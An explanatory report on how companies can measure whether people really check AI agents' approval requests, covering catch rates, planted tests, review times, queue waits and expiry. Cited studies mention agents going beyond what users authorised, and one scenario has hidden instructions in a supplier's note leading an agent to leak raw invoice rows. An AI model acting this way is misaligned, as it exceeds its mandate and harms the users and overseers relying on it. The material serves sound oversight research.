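Early in a session, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they rejected about 5%, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. For comparison, two people sharing the wholesaler's 1,780 requests would each handle about 40 per working day.

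Because Anthropic sells the product, an independent replication would be valuable. The published results also lack a false alarm rate for this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have caught 100%. Indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the result, because Anthropic found in separate tests in March that the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. In the same tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Those 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the check may miss more often.

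The testers were also working with code that wasn't theirs, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have read the prompt more closely. A shell command is harder to judge than a supplier invoice, which a trained accounts clerk can compare with an order and a contract. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what the wholesaler's reviewers would catch.

Expert reviewers can still miss most errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which scientific peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript. Training the reviewers helped little. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if they read what they approve, and a company has to measure whether its own staff do.

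### Catch rates in office and everyday tasks

Two independent experiments found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. One group of 34 people approved or refused each action separately.

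In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared four approval screens by giving 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the report. The final request, to send the report to an approved auditor, looks harmless unless the reviewer can see where the report's contents came from.

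| Study | What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Yan | Plain description of each action | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Short description | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Exact values added | 57% | 10% |
| Hossain and colleagues | User's instruction and full event log added | 68% | 13% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 76% | 14% |

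Better information raised the catch rate considerably in the second study, although the last increase, from the log to the stated consequence, could be due to chance. False alarms also rose, so some of the improvement may have come from reviewers being more willing to refuse proposals. A company that reports only the catch rate would miss the rise in false alarms.

Catch rates also varied with the type of mistake. In Yan's study, 27 of the 34 people refused to let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 4 refused an unrequested call to the airport. Some who allowed the call may have wanted it. An average catch rate therefore depends on which mistakes are in the test and on who decided what counted as a mistake.

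Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily restore attention. Another group in Yan's study wrote standing rules in advance and then received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because each person's rules determined which actions they saw.

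Asking reviewers how confident they are also can't replace testing whether they catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced silent defects. When they missed a defect, they were often still highly confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

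None of these catch rates applies directly to the wholesaler. Wrong proposals made up 39% of the actions in Yan's study and 50% in the other, and participants rejected at least a quarter of everything they saw. The wholesaler's reviewers reject 2.9%. They could not be rejecting even 8% of the correct proposals unless most proposals were wrong.

### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a larger gap among people playing a game in which they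 searched for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Professional training doesn't remove the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found it in airport staff (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, 2013). The screeners did better in a set of images with many banned objects, and the improvement lasted into the next set, where they were rare again (Hopkin, *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*).

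When targets are rare, people become less inclined to report one. They find fewer targets, raise fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to mind wandering.

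In the equation, *h* and *f* both tend to fall when *b* falls. Reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of an agent's mistakes as the agent improves. The company usually still benefits, because there are fewer mistakes to miss. In the 2005 experiment, missed targets fell from 3.5% of all images to 0.3%, even though the share of targets missed quadrupled.

The wholesaler's reviewers would probably do better than Anthropic's testers, who had no stake in the outcome, because the money is real. But caring about the result wouldn't fully protect them from the effect of a long run of sound invoices. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivated people miss fewer rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards also helped, but rarity had the stronger influence when the two conflicted. The size of the effect may differ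 for invoices, since checking an account number against a file is a different task from scanning a cluttered image.

### How airports test their screeners

Airport security has long used threat image projection to measure how well screeners detect rare threats. Software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software reveals that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the inserted threats. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work if their detection rate falls below a minimum.

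The 88% probably overstates the screeners' performance. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the inserted images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic, for instance because a gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. The share was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside bags. Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on the inserted images also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

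Tests of this kind can also improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which students searched for letters, with extra displays containing a known target scattered among the ordinary ones. In the last experiment, detection of the letter that appeared most often in the extra displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose by only three points, which could be chance. In an earlier experiment, detection didn't improve at all for a letter that never appeared in the extra displays. For the wholesaler, this suggests that tests with duplicate invoices would do little to help reviewers notice changed bank details.

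The benefit is uncertain outside the laboratory. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies, of which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no rise in false alarms, but the letters in their task were so simple that false alarms hardly ever occurred. Planted tests are therefore better justified as a way to measure detection than as a way to improve it.

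### Running planted tests on approval requests

A planted test is a deliberately wrong proposal sent to a reviewer, with execution disabled, to measure the catch rate. The result applies only to the kinds of error in the test, so the best source of test proposals is the company's own past mistakes. Each risk tier needs its own tests. For the medium tier, the wholesaler could use a $110 refund that the customer has already received. For the high tier, it could use a change of bank details requested from an email address that is one letter off.

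 In the low tier, an address correction applied to the wrong customer would do.

Some tests should contain errors that show up only in earlier steps, such as a payment split in two to stay under a limit. Even with the two most informative screens in the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers caught only 68% of such errors, compared with 79% of those visible in the request itself. Before using a test, the company should have a colleague confirm that the proposal is wrong and that a reviewer could tell this from the information on the screen. Another colleague can try to pick the tests out of a batch of real requests. If that is easy, the measured catch rate will be too high, as it was at the airport.

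A test proposal must not be carried out, even if a reviewer approves it. The payment software should refuse any proposal marked as a test, because an approval tool can run a call despite a rejection, as LangChain's sometimes does. The reviewer must not see the mark. The company should also leave tests out of its ordinary figures. If reviewers approved 28 of 40 tests and rejected the other 12, including them would lower the wholesaler's approval rate from 97.1% to 96.5%, even though nobody had handled real requests differently.

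How often a company should test depends on its purpose. Forty tests a month would be about one for every 45 real requests, which adds little work. In their experiments with two target letters, Becker and colleagues used one test for every three ordinary displays, which would be about 593 a month at the wholesaler. A company that tests at the lower frequency will learn its catch rate but shouldn't expect the tests alone to improve it much. It should spread the tests at random over the day and record how many requests the reviewer had decided before each one, to see whether the catch rate falls as that number rises, as it did among Anthropic's testers.

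Staff should know that tests take place, but not when or in what form. Secret tests would damage trust, and reviewers would hear about them after the first one. Knowing about the tests may make people more careful, in which case the measured rate holds only while the tests continue. The software should reveal a test as soon as the reviewer decides, so that someone who catches a forged change of bank details doesn't spend hours calling the supplier and the police.

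When a reviewer misses a planted error, the company should show them what was wrong and where it was visible. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback for missed tests, partly because people can't learn from a planted target they never notice. A miss in the high tier is also a reason to recheck that reviewer's recent approvals of the same kind. But one miss is weak evidence about a person, and punishing it would encourage reviewers to reject anything unusual. If most of the team misses the same error, the company should improve the approval screen, add a rule that catches the error automatically, or require a second reviewer.

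### Twelve caught out of 40

Suppose the wholesaler runs 40 planted tests in its invented month and the reviewers catch 12, counting a correction as a catch if it removes the planted error. The measured catch rate is 30%, but a different 40 tests would have produced a somewhat different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count:

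(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of tests, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.30 and *n* = 40, the formula gives (0.348 ± 0.150) ÷ 1.096, or 18% to 45%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a similar range here but fails when the measured rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the reviewers had caught none of the 40, it would give a range of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 9%.

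This interval rules out a catch rate of 97%, but it is too wide to rank individual reviewers. If four reviewers took ten tests each and one caught three, that person's interval would be 11% to 60%. Ten months of tests at the same catch rate, with 120 caught out of 400, would narrow the team's interval to between 26% and 35%.

Suppose a second accountant examines the 49 rejected requests and finds that 40 were wrong and 9 were sound. If reviewers caught 30% of the wrong proposals, there were about 133 wrong proposals in total, and reviewers approved about 93 of them. Across the whole interval for the catch rate, the number of wrong proposals approved could be anywhere from 48 to 181. Reviewers would also have rejected 9 of about 1,559 sound proposals, a false alarm rate of about 0.6%. These estimates assume that real errors are as hard to catch as the planted ones. If the planted ones were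 easier to catch, reviewers approved even more wrong proposals.

The wholesaler can check that assumption by auditing approved requests, much as it does automatic actions. If an accountant draws 200 of the 1,643 at random and finds 3 errors, the estimate is 25 for the month, with a Wilson interval of 8 to 71. That is well below the 93 predicted from the planted tests, but the two ranges overlap between 48 and 71, so chance could explain the difference. If audits keep finding fewer errors than the planted tests predict, then probably either the planted errors are harder to catch than the real ones or the accountant is missing some of the same mistakes the reviewers miss.

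## What does the time taken to decide reveal?

Decision latency is the time from the creation of an approval request to the reviewer's decision. It consists of waiting time, which lasts until a reviewer first opens the request, and review time, which runs from then until the decision. In the example of the packaging supplier, the reviewer opened the request at 9:40 and accepted it at 9:43. If the software had created it at 9:05, the decision latency would be 38 minutes, with 35 minutes of waiting and 3 of review.

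A long wait creates friction by delaying the supplier's payment and stalling the agent's task. A very short review suggests that nobody read the request. Total latency includes both the wait and the review, so it can hide a very short review. A payment that waits almost 38 minutes and gets five seconds of review has the same latency as one that waits 35 minutes and gets three minutes of review.

To separate waiting from reviewing, the log needs the time when a person first opened the request. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests at a software company and counted the wait as over when someone other than the author first reviewed or commented. They excluded bots, whose responses within seconds would have made the wait look too short. Any reading before that first review or comment still counts as waiting in their data. A company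 that logs each time a reviewer opens a request can measure review time more accurately, particularly if the clock stops when the reviewer switches to another window.

### Medians, 90th percentiles and tiers

Suppose reviewers spend 20 seconds on each of nine high-tier requests and 37 minutes on the tenth, which requires a phone call to the supplier. The mean review time is 4 minutes, which suggests careful review, but the median is 20 seconds.

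The median wait describes a typical request, and only the slowest tenth of requests wait longer than the 90th percentile. Even with a median of ten minutes, one request in ten could sit unopened over a weekend. For review time, the shortest times matter more, so the 10th percentile is worth reporting too.

Requests that expire without a decision have no decision latency, and leaving them out makes the process look faster. In the high tier of the invented month, 28 of the 280 requests (10%) expired. If they are counted, the tier's 90th-percentile latency is at least as long as the slowest decision.

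These figures need to be separate for each tier, because 1,140 of the 1,780 requests are in the medium tier and would dominate any overall median. Review times should also differ between tiers, since a reviewer has to call the supplier on a known number to check a change of bank details, while an address correction may need only a glance. If the median review takes 30 seconds in both tiers, either reviewers are spending too long on addresses or they aren't checking the bank details. Total latency is a poor basis for this comparison, because reviewers may open large payments first, which shortens the latency of high-tier requests.

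Hsu and colleagues' evidence on whether human approval is real includes the distribution of approval times and the rates of edits and rejections.

### How waiting grows with the workload

If each of the wholesaler's 1,780 requests takes 4 minutes to review, the total is about 119 hours. That would occupy one reviewer for 74% of a 160-hour month and leave 41 hours free, which sounds comfortable. The simplest queue model gives the mean time from a request's creation to the decision:

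mean time to a decision = *s* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

Here *s* is the mean review time and *ρ* is the share of the month the reviewer is busy. With *s* = 4 minutes and *ρ* = 0.742, the mean time to a decision is about 15 minutes, including 11 minutes of waiting. If the number of requests rises by 25%, to 2,225, the reviewer is busy 93% of the time and the mean time to a decision rises to about 55 minutes. The 90th percentile rises from about 36 minutes to just over two hours.

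The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that a single reviewer handles them in order and has no other work. It also assumes that no request expires, that the clock runs only during working hours, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly 4 minutes, the mean time to a decision would be a little under 10 minutes instead of 15. Waits would be longer if the agent submitted all its invoices at nine in the morning, or if the reviewer spent half the day in meetings. Because the clock stops outside working hours, the model also leaves out the 15 hours that a request created at six in the evening waits before anyone is at work. The exact minutes are therefore less useful than the general result that waits grow much faster than the workload once a reviewer has little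 free time.

Adding a second reviewer to the original queue would cut the average wait from 11 minutes to less than one. A single reviewer could also cope with more requests by reading faster. Suppose 25% more requests arrive and the average review shrinks from 4 minutes to 3 minutes 12 seconds. The reviewer is again busy 74% of the time, and the mean time to a decision falls to about 12 minutes, which is less than before the extra requests arrived. A manager who tracked only the time to a decision would see an improvement, even though the reviewer now spends a fifth less time on each request.

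### When a company doubled its output

He and colleagues studied how review changed at a company after a similar increase in work. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

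| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval with no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so this doesn't prove that people had stopped checking. Reviewers also didn't hurry AI-written changes through. After adjusting for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that these changes took about 20% longer than others to be merged or closed after the first human review. But that period includes any time the author spent responding, so it isn't a measure of reading time.

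The company's overall speed was misleading in the way the queue model suggests. The 90th percentile of time from first commit to merge peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For changes that received a written human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure fell because more changes were merged without such a comment.

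Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers didn't spend disproportionate time fixing bugs after their AI-written changes were merged. Perhaps many of the lost reviews would have caught little, or the AI reviewers caught the same faults. But reversals happen only when someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the change, so this measure misses undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. The data also came from a single company with generous AI budgets, whose developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI.

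The difference in review is smaller in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories and found that pull requests with traces of AI were typically less likely to get a review from another person, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced most of it. A company with several agents should similarly check whether one of them accounts for most of its very short reviews.

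### 1.2 seconds per insurance claim

The best-known case of review times casting doubt on whether reviewers were really checking comes from health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, the denials took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 20,000 hours they would have taken at four minutes each.

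The system, called PxDx, compared the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. Doctors then signed off on denying the mismatched claims in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said 50 took about ten seconds. According to internal records, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. One patient, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, and an independent reviewer eventually found the test justified. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, so a small number of overturned denials would reveal little about how many denials were wrong.

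Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as simple matching software, used after treatment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that denials through PxDx made up less than 1% of its claims and that most patients paid nothing extra. In the court filing *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, Cigna's lawyers (2025) called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They also argued that doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies already developed from medical evidence.

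Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and no court has yet decided whether the reviews were adequate. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), a federal judge dismissed some claims but let others proceed. He rejected Cigna's reading of its plans, under which an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on October 30, 2026, to approve a class of 3 million members. *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that briefing on the class continue until March 2027, and cites an existing order that sets the trial for November 30, 2027.

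Much of the dispute is about what the doctors were supposed to check. If they had to judge a patient's medical need from the file, 1.2 seconds is too short. If they only had to confirm that two codes didn't match, a few seconds per claim might be enough, and software could do most of the checking. The wholesaler should therefore write down what each type of approval requires before it decides which review times are too short.

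It should also be careful about setting speed targets. Reviewers read less when they have a target for review time, although a target for waiting time encourages them to open requests promptly. According to a later article from the same investigation, carried by the physicians' organisation PNHP, Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to authorise a treatment in advance. Some of the company's doctors objected that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

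### When a quick decision is sound

A clerk who has paid the same office rent every month for six years can recognise a correct request in five seconds, while someone new to the job may need two minutes to reach the same decision. Comparing each reviewer's times with their own past times on similar requests is therefore fairer than comparing them with the team's average.

Approving actions in batches can also make sound decisions look careless. If a lorry breaks down and 40 customers are each due a $110 refund, a reviewer might spend six minutes checking the delivery list and then approve all 40 refunds together. Depending on how the software divides the time, the log could show nine seconds per refund, or six minutes for the first and almost nothing for the other 39. Recording a batch identifier and the total time avoids this confusion. The reviewer still has to check what differs between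 the refunds, such as whether any customer has already received the money.

Sometimes the checking happens before the reviewer opens the request. The reviewer may have discussed a payment with the supplier that morning, or read all its details in a notification that has an "approve" button. The software can record when the notification appeared and whether the reviewer opened the invoice, but it has no record of a phone call unless the reviewer adds a note. If an automatic check has already matched the account number, the reviewer has less to do, so the expected review time should be shorter.

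Experiments also show that quick decisions can catch errors. Yan's participants who decided on every action took an average of 142.1 seconds to make 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Their catch rate was still 60%, although eight seconds would be too short for a supplier contract. The group with standing rules answered 39% fewer prompts but spent 128.8 seconds in total, including the time to write the rules. The difference between the two times could be due to chance, so the number of prompts alone is a poor measure of how long supervision takes.

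Long reviews can be ineffective too. *Looks Fine to Me* tracked participants' gaze and actions as they supervised a coding agent, and found that those who missed defects had often run generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem. Some saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully, but self-reports don't establish whether they did.

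Planted tests can show whether speed is a problem for a particular team. The wholesaler should group reviewers by their usual speed on ordinary requests, then compare the groups' catch rates. Grouping by the time spent on each test would be misleading, because someone who spots an error may slow down to investigate it and write a reason. If the faster half of the team catches 3 of 20 planted errors and the slower half catches 9 of 20, the wholesaler has reason to look more closely at the faster group. But a difference this large could still be due to chance, so it should keep testing before drawing a conclusion.

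### A lower bound from reading time

A company can set a minimum plausible review time by counting the words a reviewer has to read. Suppose the approval screen for a large payment has 120 words and a reviewer reads 240 words per minute, or four per second. Reading the whole screen takes 30 seconds. Some people read twice as fast, so 15 seconds is a more cautious limit. At four words per second, a reviewer could read only about five words in Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds.

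An expert may safely skip half the words on a screen, so the time needed to read them all is not the best minimum for an approval. The company can set a better minimum by asking an experienced colleague to work through 20 realistic requests, some with planted errors, as fast as possible without missing any errors. The colleague's fastest correct approval in each tier becomes the minimum time for that tier. The company should repeat the exercise whenever it changes the screen.

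The limit should apply only to approvals. A reviewer who sees a wrong account number can reject a payment in three seconds, but to approve it they have to check everything that could be wrong. At Cigna, doctors were supposed to review denials, so the limit would apply to those instead.

Suppose 84 of the wholesaler's 238 high-tier approvals took less than 15 seconds. The wholesaler could report that 35% of approvals in the tier were too fast for the reviewer to have read the request on the screen. It should have a second person re-examine these fast approvals, except those with a batch or earlier check on record. The reviewer did not necessarily read the other 65% of requests, because a request can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

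The time needed to read what is on the screen is also only a minimum, because judging a request can take longer. The command `python3 setup.py`, the example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, takes about a second to read but far longer to judge. A reviewer can read "change account number to the one in the attached letter" in three seconds without learning whether the letter is genuine. For such requests, the limit should include the time to open the evidence, and the log should record whether anyone opened it.

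### Forced delays

A company that finds many fast approvals won't get more checking by disabling the "approve" button for the first 15 seconds. People who don't read the request can look at another window until the button works, and those who read it anyway lose nothing. The delay also spoils the measurement, because approvals that used to take two seconds now take 16 and exceed the limit for a fast approval.

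If the delay added 15 seconds to every review at the wholesaler, one reviewer would lose about seven hours a month. In the queue model, the mean time to a decision would rise from about 15 minutes to 20, because a longer review also holds up the requests waiting behind it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend adding friction at strategic points, providing screens that help people regain an understanding of what the agent is doing, and rotating reviewers to protect their attention. For a change of bank details, the wholesaler could require the reviewer to enter the last four digits of the account number, as read out by the supplier over the phone. The reviewer can't meet this requirement just by waiting. The software should hide the digits in the request until the reviewer has typed an answer, so that the reviewer can't copy them. To find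 out whether the extra step is worth the time, the wholesaler could introduce it for a random half of these requests and include planted tests in both halves.

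## What do changed and expired requests reveal?

The modification rate is the share of approved proposals that the reviewer changed before approving. In the wholesaler's invented month, reviewers changed 95 of the 1,643 proposals they approved, or 5.8%. The rate was 2.0% in the low tier (7 of 345), 5.7% in the medium tier (60 of 1,060) and 11.8% in the high tier (28 of 238).

A change is strong evidence that someone read the request. Anyone can click "approve" without reading, but a reviewer who lowers an invoice from $4,180 to $3,971 must have known about the credit note. The evidence covers only the field that changed, though, and the reviewer may not have looked at the account number. A change can also introduce an error, so the software should check an edited proposal against the rules again. Otherwise a reviewer could raise a $4,900 payment to $5,200 and leave it in the medium tier.

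A low modification rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate. Sometimes the software doesn't let reviewers edit requests, so the rate is zero however carefully they read. Zapier, a service that automates tasks across business applications, lets a company make the content of a request read-only. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, one for simple confirmation and one that lets the person modify the values.

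### Material changes and changes of wording

The company should report material changes separately, because correcting an account number matters more than correcting a comma. For a payment, material changes are those to the amount, recipient or date. Suppose 52 of the wholesaler's 95 changes were to the amount, 9 to the recipient, 14 to the date and 20 to wording alone. The material modification rate is then 75 of 1,643, or 4.6%.

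Software can do most of this sorting if the log has both the proposed and the approved values. Zapier stores a reviewer's edits in separate fields beside the submitted content, which makes the comparison easy. Someone should still read a sample of the wording changes, because replacing "we will refund you" with "we will look into a refund" in an email to a customer changes what the company has promised.

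In studies of pull requests, the share that changed depends on what was counted as a change. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 475 merged pull requests written with Claude Code and found that 45.1% changed between submission and merging. The share for comparable pull requests by people was about 42%, so frequent changes are normal in software and don't show that the agent did poor work. Of the Claude Code pull requests that changed, 47.7% received bug fixes, 29.0% documentation updates and 23.4% style corrections, and some received more than one kind. Claude co-authored revisions in 41.1% of them, so a log should record whether a person or an agent made each change.

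*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) found visible reviewer involvement in only 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests. It counted changes that a reviewer made or prompted, while the other study counted any revision after submission, including the developer's own. The two studies also had different mixes of agents. Reviewers were involved in 29 of 49 merged pull requests from Copilot, but only 1 of 167 from Codex, whose users may have made their corrections before the pull request was opened.

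In half of the 56 cases that involved a reviewer, the reviewer changed the code directly, and in the other half the agent revised its own work after the reviewer gave feedback. At the wholesaler, a revision by the agent would appear as a rejection followed by an approval without changes, so the modification rate would not count it. The company can find these cases by looking for a rejected proposal followed by a corrected one with the same task identifier.

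### When reviewers keep making the same change

A single correction fixes one payment, but a group of similar corrections can point to a fault that the company could fix once. Suppose the wholesaler finds these groups among its 75 material changes:

| Change | Number | Probable cause | Remedy |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Deducting a credit note that the agent had retrieved | 31 | Fault in the agent | Correct its instructions and test it on past invoices |
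| Moving a payment to the next Thursday, when the company pays suppliers | 12 | Missing rule | Have software set the date |
| Replacing a recipient taken from an old customer list | 7 | Poor data source | Update or disconnect the list |

The diagnosis depends on what information the agent had. If it couldn't see the credit notes, better instructions wouldn't help. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) has a similar category for pull requests that failed because the agent couldn't access necessary information, such as private data in another project. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* has an example of a task that a rule could handle. In 21.0% of the changed pull requests, the revisions included housekeeping, such as updating version numbers that the agent had overlooked.

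The company should also check who made the changes. If one reviewer made 29 of the 31 credit-note deductions, colleagues with similar invoices have probably been approving overpayments. Fixing the credit-note fault would lower the material modification rate from 4.6% to 2.7%, and a manager should not take that drop as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

Rejections can reveal such patterns too, but only if reviewers give reasons. Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicate work, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

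### What happens when nobody answers

The expiry rate is the share of approval requests that lapse with no decision. At the wholesaler, 88 of 1,780 requests expired, or 4.9%. The rate was 2.8% in the low tier, 4.4% in the medium tier and 10.0% in the high tier.

An expired request at the wholesaler doesn't run, but software products handle expiry differently. Microsoft's *Define approvals and checks* covers Azure Pipelines, a tool for deploying software. Microsoft also documents the time limit for requests in Power Automate, its automation product. Elastic has an approval step for automated workflows, such as isolating a computer after a security alert, and GitHub can hold a deployment for approval.

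| System | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| HiveMQ | 5 minutes by default | The action runs by default; a company can choose to skip or cancel it |
| Zapier | Set by the company | The workflow continues or stops, as the company chose |
| Elastic | 24 hours by default | The step fails |
| Microsoft Azure Pipelines | Set by the company | The deployment stage doesn't run |
| GitHub | 30 days | The deployment job fails |
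| Microsoft Power Automate | 29.5 days | The approval times out, and a workflow still running at 30 days fails |

In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), four of the five harnesses tested waited indefinitely for an answer to a request. Their expiry rate would always be zero, so a company using one should report the age of its oldest open requests instead.

If the action proceeds when time runs out, the approval step becomes a delay during which someone may object. In the queue model with one reviewer, the mean time to a decision was about 15 minutes. With HiveMQ's default limit of 5 minutes, about 72% of actions would go ahead before the reviewer decided, assuming the reviewer still worked through every request. A later rejection could not prevent the action, and the company should log it as a possible error to reverse.

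Proceeding can still be safer than waiting. For example, if an agent proposes to freeze a customer's account because a thief appears to be using it, an unnecessary freeze is easier to undo than a theft. For a large payment, the company should cancel the request or escalate it to another reviewer. A company that escalates requests should count each missed first deadline. Otherwise, its expiry rate would fall even if the original reviewers were as slow as before.

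A company also has to distinguish expired requests from decisions in its log. According to Zapier's *Special step run statuses in Human in the Loop actions*, if a request times out and the workflow continues, the request has the status "Success", the same as an approved one. So does a request that a reviewer declined, if the company set the workflow to continue. To count real approvals, a company needs the separate decision field, which Zapier sets to "approved" when a reviewer approves. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes the opposite confusion, in which software cancels an open request when it restarts and then treats the cancellation as a person's refusal.

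### Overload, unclear ownership and silent refusal

Reviewers may let requests expire because they have too many, because nobody knows whose job it is to answer, or because they don't want to approve but would rather not refuse openly. The time each reviewer opened the request helps to separate these causes. Suppose the 28 expired requests in the wholesaler's high tier fall into these groups:

- Nobody opened 17 of them, and all 17 arrived on busy afternoons when the queue was long. This suggests overload, which the company could address with more reviewers or fewer requests.
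- Nobody opened another 5, although the queue was short. The software had sent them to a shared inbox, where each person could assume that someone else would answer. Assigning each request to a named person would help.
- Reviewers opened the remaining 6 and left them undecided. These may be silent refusals, but a reviewer could also have been waiting for a supplier to call back, so the company should ask.

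If all 6 were refusals, the high tier's rejection rate would rise from 14 of 252 decisions (5.6%) to 20 of 258 (7.8%). A reviewer who doubts a payment but can't prove it is wrong may find it easier to let the request expire. An "I need more information" button would let that reviewer record the doubt instead.

Abandoned pull requests have the same ambiguity. Ehsani and colleagues attributed 38% of rejections to a lack of human involvement, and these often followed long inactivity or automatic closure. The maintainers may have been too busy to review the proposals, or they may have seen them and decided to ignore them. Studies can also exclude such cases when they select their data. Peralta and colleagues removed the 654 of 4,274 rejected pull requests that had no human comments. That was reasonable for studying reviewers' reasons, but a company that did the same would remove the requests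 its reviewers had ignored.

### Keeping expired requests in the latency figures

Decision latency leaves out requests that expired or are still open, so the time limit can change the figure. Suppose reviewers decide five of ten requests after 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10 hours. When the month ends, two others have been open for 3 hours and three have expired after 24 hours. The median latency is 4 hours. If the company shortened its limit to 5 hours, only the first three decisions would count and the median would fall to 2 hours, even though the reviewers worked no faster.

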